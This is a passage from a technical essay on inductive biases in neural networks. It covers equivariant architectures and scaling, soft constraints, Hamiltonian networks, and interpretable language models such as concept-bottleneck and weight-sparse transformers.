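The researchers also trained the standard network with data augmentation, applying random rotations and other symmetry operations to its training examples. After thousands of passes through a small dataset, this network was as accurate as the equivariant one. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network kept its lead. So on this task the architecture's lasting advantage was in computation, although the usual argument for built-in knowledge is that it saves data.

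Even the "free" network had a good deal of knowledge built in. It ignored the order in which the objects' surfaces were listed and moved each object as a rigid whole. In early trials, enforcing rigidity improved the predictions substantially.

### A lead that grows

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a larger effect in chemistry. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each atom. The error again followed the form F / C^γ. A smaller F lowers the error by the same factor at every budget, while a larger γ lowers it by a factor that grows with the budget.

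| Network | Rotation symmetry | γ | Reduction in error from ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | None | 0.14 | 28% |
| EGNN | Built in, using arrows | 0.17 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed geometric features | 0.40 | 60% |

Each tenfold increase in computation widens the gap between the first and last networks by a factor of about 1.8. The slopes also steepened in this order when the researchers measured GPU-hours, the time spent on the processors, which partly answers the objection about slow implementations.

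Symmetry alone can't explain the whole difference, because the last three networks all have it built in and their exponents still range from 0.17 to 0.40. Within eSEN, raising the level of geometric detail also increased the exponent, though the simpler version was already equivariant. The exponent improves only slightly from the network without built-in symmetry to the simplest equivariant one, and most of the improvement comes with richer descriptions of shape. These descriptions are also expert knowledge, since designers chose them to suit how atoms interact, but they add to the network instead of constraining it.

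Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried a soft constraint, training the unconstrained network on each molecule and five rotated copies of it, with the errors on the copies added to the loss. This left γ unchanged and required six times as much computation per example. In a separate test with 1% of the data and 100 passes, augmentation prevented overfitting, but eSEN's lead over the augmented network still grew with computation.

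Equivariance helped at every compute budget tested in both studies, but the results differ on whether its advantage grows with the budget. The collision study compares two similar transformers, so it isolates the effect of symmetry better. The chemistry study covers more designs but changes several things at once. Neither study tested budgets close to those of the largest training runs.

Evidence from protein structure prediction points the other way. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 built rotation and position symmetry into the part of the network that places the atoms. Its successor, AlphaFold 3 (2024), dropped this and relied on augmentation. Brehmer and colleagues report that the developers of AlphaFold 3, and those of a program that predicts the shapes of small molecules, found no benefit in equivariant architectures. AlphaFold 3 is evidence that a leading system can do without the constraint,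 but weaker evidence about what the constraint contributes, because it also changed how it generates structures and which molecules it covers. A simpler architecture can be worth using even if it needs more computation, because engineers can change it and speed it up more easily.

### Letting the network depart from the rule

Designers who suspect that a rule is only roughly true can keep it and give the network a way around it. *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints* (2021) places an unrestricted path beside the constrained one in every layer. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) writes out the formulas, which amount to

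layer weights = W₁ + W₂

penalty = (sum of squares of W₁) / 2σ₁² + (sum of squares of W₂) / 2σ₂²

Here W₁ obeys the rule and W₂ is unrestricted. The designer makes σ₂ much smaller than σ₁, which heavily penalizes the use of W₂. The same method works for other restrictions, such as allowing only nearby inputs to interact.

Suppose a steady wind makes objects respond 10% more strongly in the east–west direction. The ideal weights are then (1.1, 0) and (0, 1), which break the rotation rule. The network can split them into a permitted part, (1.05, 0) and (0, 1.05), and a free part, (0.05, 0) and (0, −0.05). The penalty on the free part is 0.25 when σ₂ = 0.1 and would be only 0.0025 if σ₂ were 1.

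What happens when the rule is wrong depends on how the penalty is weighed against the data. Suppose the constrained path misses the right answer by d, and the free path supplies a correction r. If the errors are added up over n examples and the penalty counts once, training minimises

n(d − r)² + λr²

and the best correction is r = d × n/(n + λ). With λ = 100, the free path supplies half the missing amount after 100 examples and 99% after 10,000. The fixed 0.05 in the opening calculation has become a term that shrinks as data accumulate.

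*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) uses a version with a different balance:

loss = mean squared error + β × average of (free path's output)²

Both terms are now averages, so more data doesn't change their relative weight. The best correction is d/(1 + β), so with β = 1, half the missing amount remains however much data is added. A large β brings back the hard constraint, and β = 0 removes it.

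Either version gives up the guarantee. In the wind example, the input (1, 0) produces (1.1, 0), but the same input after a quarter turn produces (0, 1) instead of (0, 1.1). This is correct if there is a wind. Otherwise it is an error that the architecture does not prevent, so someone has to measure how far the trained network departs from the rule. Augmentation has the same limitation. The 2026 preprint, a weak source because it is a log of small experiments, reports that augmentation let a free network match the constrained one on the task but did not make it exactly equivariant. When the training rotations covered only part of the range, increasing the scale closed neither the gap in task performance nor the gap in equivariance.

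DeepCTRL, a method from Google, postpones the decision about how much to trust the rule. *Controlling Neural Networks with Rule Representations* (2021) describes a network whose user sets the rule's strength at the time of use, without retraining. The basic idea can be written as

loss = α × (cost of breaking the rule) + (1 − α) × (error on the data)

where α varies between 0 and 1 during training and the network receives its value, so that it learns a whole range of compromises. Suppose the data suggest an answer of 5 and the rule says the answer can't exceed 4. If both costs are squared distances, the best output is 4α + 5(1 − α), which is 5 at α = 0, 4.5 at α = 0.5 and 4 at α = 1.

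If the rule is wrong and the true answer is 5, setting α to 0.5 leaves an error of 0.5, which the user can remove by lowering α. The paper's suggested uses include testing candidate rules, by checking which strength predicts best on labelled examples, and adapting a network to conditions in which the rule holds more or less firmly than before. But in this example every setting below 1 breaks the rule, and even at 1 the rule remains a soft constraint.

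### Finding the assumption that matters

Instead of loosening a whole package of assumptions, designers can look for the ones that help. Hamiltonian neural networks, which predict the motion of physical systems, show why. Such a network learns a single energy function H, which depends on position q and momentum p, and calculates the motion from its slopes:

rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

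Energy then stays constant because the two contributions to its rate of change, (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) and −(∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), cancel. The same equations preserve volumes in the space of positions and momenta, a property called symplecticity. These networks had predicted motion better than neural ODEs, which learn the rates of change without such restrictions, and the conservation laws seemed a natural explanation.

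*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) separates the assumptions built into these networks and singles out a simpler one, that the motion is second-order. This means that position changes at the rate given by velocity, so the network only has to learn the acceleration. Adding this assumption alone to neural ODEs improved their predictions.

Some systems break the stronger rules built into a network. A pendulum with friction loses energy, so a network that conserves energy must get its motion wrong, however much data it has. The weaker assumption that the motion is second-order still holds for that pendulum. The tests with shuffled pathways similarly separated the effect of sparsity from the effect of biological knowledge.

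### Language models with named concepts

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) or fills in missing ones. No one has equations for language that could be built into such a model. A concept bottleneck is also harder to fit than in a network that grades X-rays with ten concepts, because a language model has to handle every subject people write about. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a bottleneck may discard information the task needs if its list of concepts is incomplete.

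Early versions had narrower aims. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built concept units into models that classify and generate text, and report that the classifiers matched and sometimes beat ordinary ones. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) applies a similar approach to proteins, letting a designer change a property of the whole molecule while the model still generates it piece by piece.

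The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a concept layer between an ordinary transformer and the final step that scores each token. The layer splits the transformer's output into three parts that add up exactly, so the score of any token is

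score = named concepts' share + unnamed concepts' share + remainder's share

The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones, which it learns by itself. Late in training, the developers limited each prediction to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts. A reader can therefore see which concepts raised a word's score and strengthen or weaken a concept to change the text.

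The remainder is there because removing it reduced the model's abilities too much. With it, the concepts accounted for 88% of the total size of the contributions after the main training. This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person can read. If the named concepts contributed 1, the unnamed concepts 3 and the remainder 0.5, the measure would be 4/4.5, or 89%, although the named concepts supplied only 22%.

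Leakage is also possible. For much of the training, the developers often replaced the predicted concepts with the labels, partly to stop the model from encoding extra information in its predictions. They phased this out later so that training would match actual use. None of their four interpretability measures tests for leakage directly. One measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts, and it rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions.

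The model can still respond to its labels. The developers strengthened randomly chosen concepts in the concept layer and had another language model score the resulting text from 0 to 2. After the main training, the text scored 1.25 for showing the concept and 1.06 for quality. At an earlier stage, asking for the concept in words had scored 0.91 and 1.59, so the concept layer gave stronger control but worse writing.

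On seven standard tests, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, against 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on six tests, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five others. The company points out that the other models used two to 16 times as much computation, so these comparisons can't isolate how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. Measuring that would require an eight-billion-parameter model trained on the same data without the layer.

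Madsen and colleagues do have such controls at smaller sizes. They conclude that the layer makes models slightly worse, by an amount that doesn't grow with scale, but the evidence is less clear. The list of concepts stays the same size, so the layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer and only 4% in Steerling-8B. The layer heavily handicaps the smallest models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper. Taken literally, the fitted curves imply that models with the layer would eventually become better than those without it, which the researchers attribute partly to this distortion.

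The layer also explains only the last step. The transformer below it has ordinary weights, so a reader can learn that the concept "contract law" favoured a word without learning why the model activated that concept. Software extracted the concepts from millions of documents and labelled the training text, so they aren't expert rules.

### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the internal steps readable too. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. The sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. Each unit then has few connections, so a person may be able to trace them.

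For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss. The model maintained its performance on a task when only the circuit was kept, and did much worse when only the circuit was removed.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has nine connections. Near the start of the model, one unit detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention unit uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it selects the matching mark.

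Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Adding text lowers the average, so the researchers predicted that long lists would make the model close too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in this model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence that the explanation was faithful, because the researchers used it to predict an error nobody had looked for.

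Such explanations take a lot of work. The researchers needed about a day to interpret each of the three circuits by hand, even though they had deliberately chosen tasks that looked simple. In more complex circuits, a concept was often spread over several units that also did other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and reports that a substantial share of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

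Sparsity makes the model easier for experts to inspect, but by itself it supplies no expert knowledge, in this case about Python. Training decides which connections remain, whereas a pathway mask sets them in advance, so people have to work out afterwards what the remaining connections do.

Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights was more capable and easier to read, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, had 175 billion weights, thousands of times as many. The researchers hope to reach GPT-3's level of ability with sparse models, but think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best models. They have also begun training sparse models alongside ordinary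 ones, with learned translations between the two, so that a readable model might help explain a more capable one.

Steerling-8B is much closer in scale to the largest language models, but those of 2024 still took roughly 130 times as many operations to train, about 10²⁵ compared with 7.6 × 10²².
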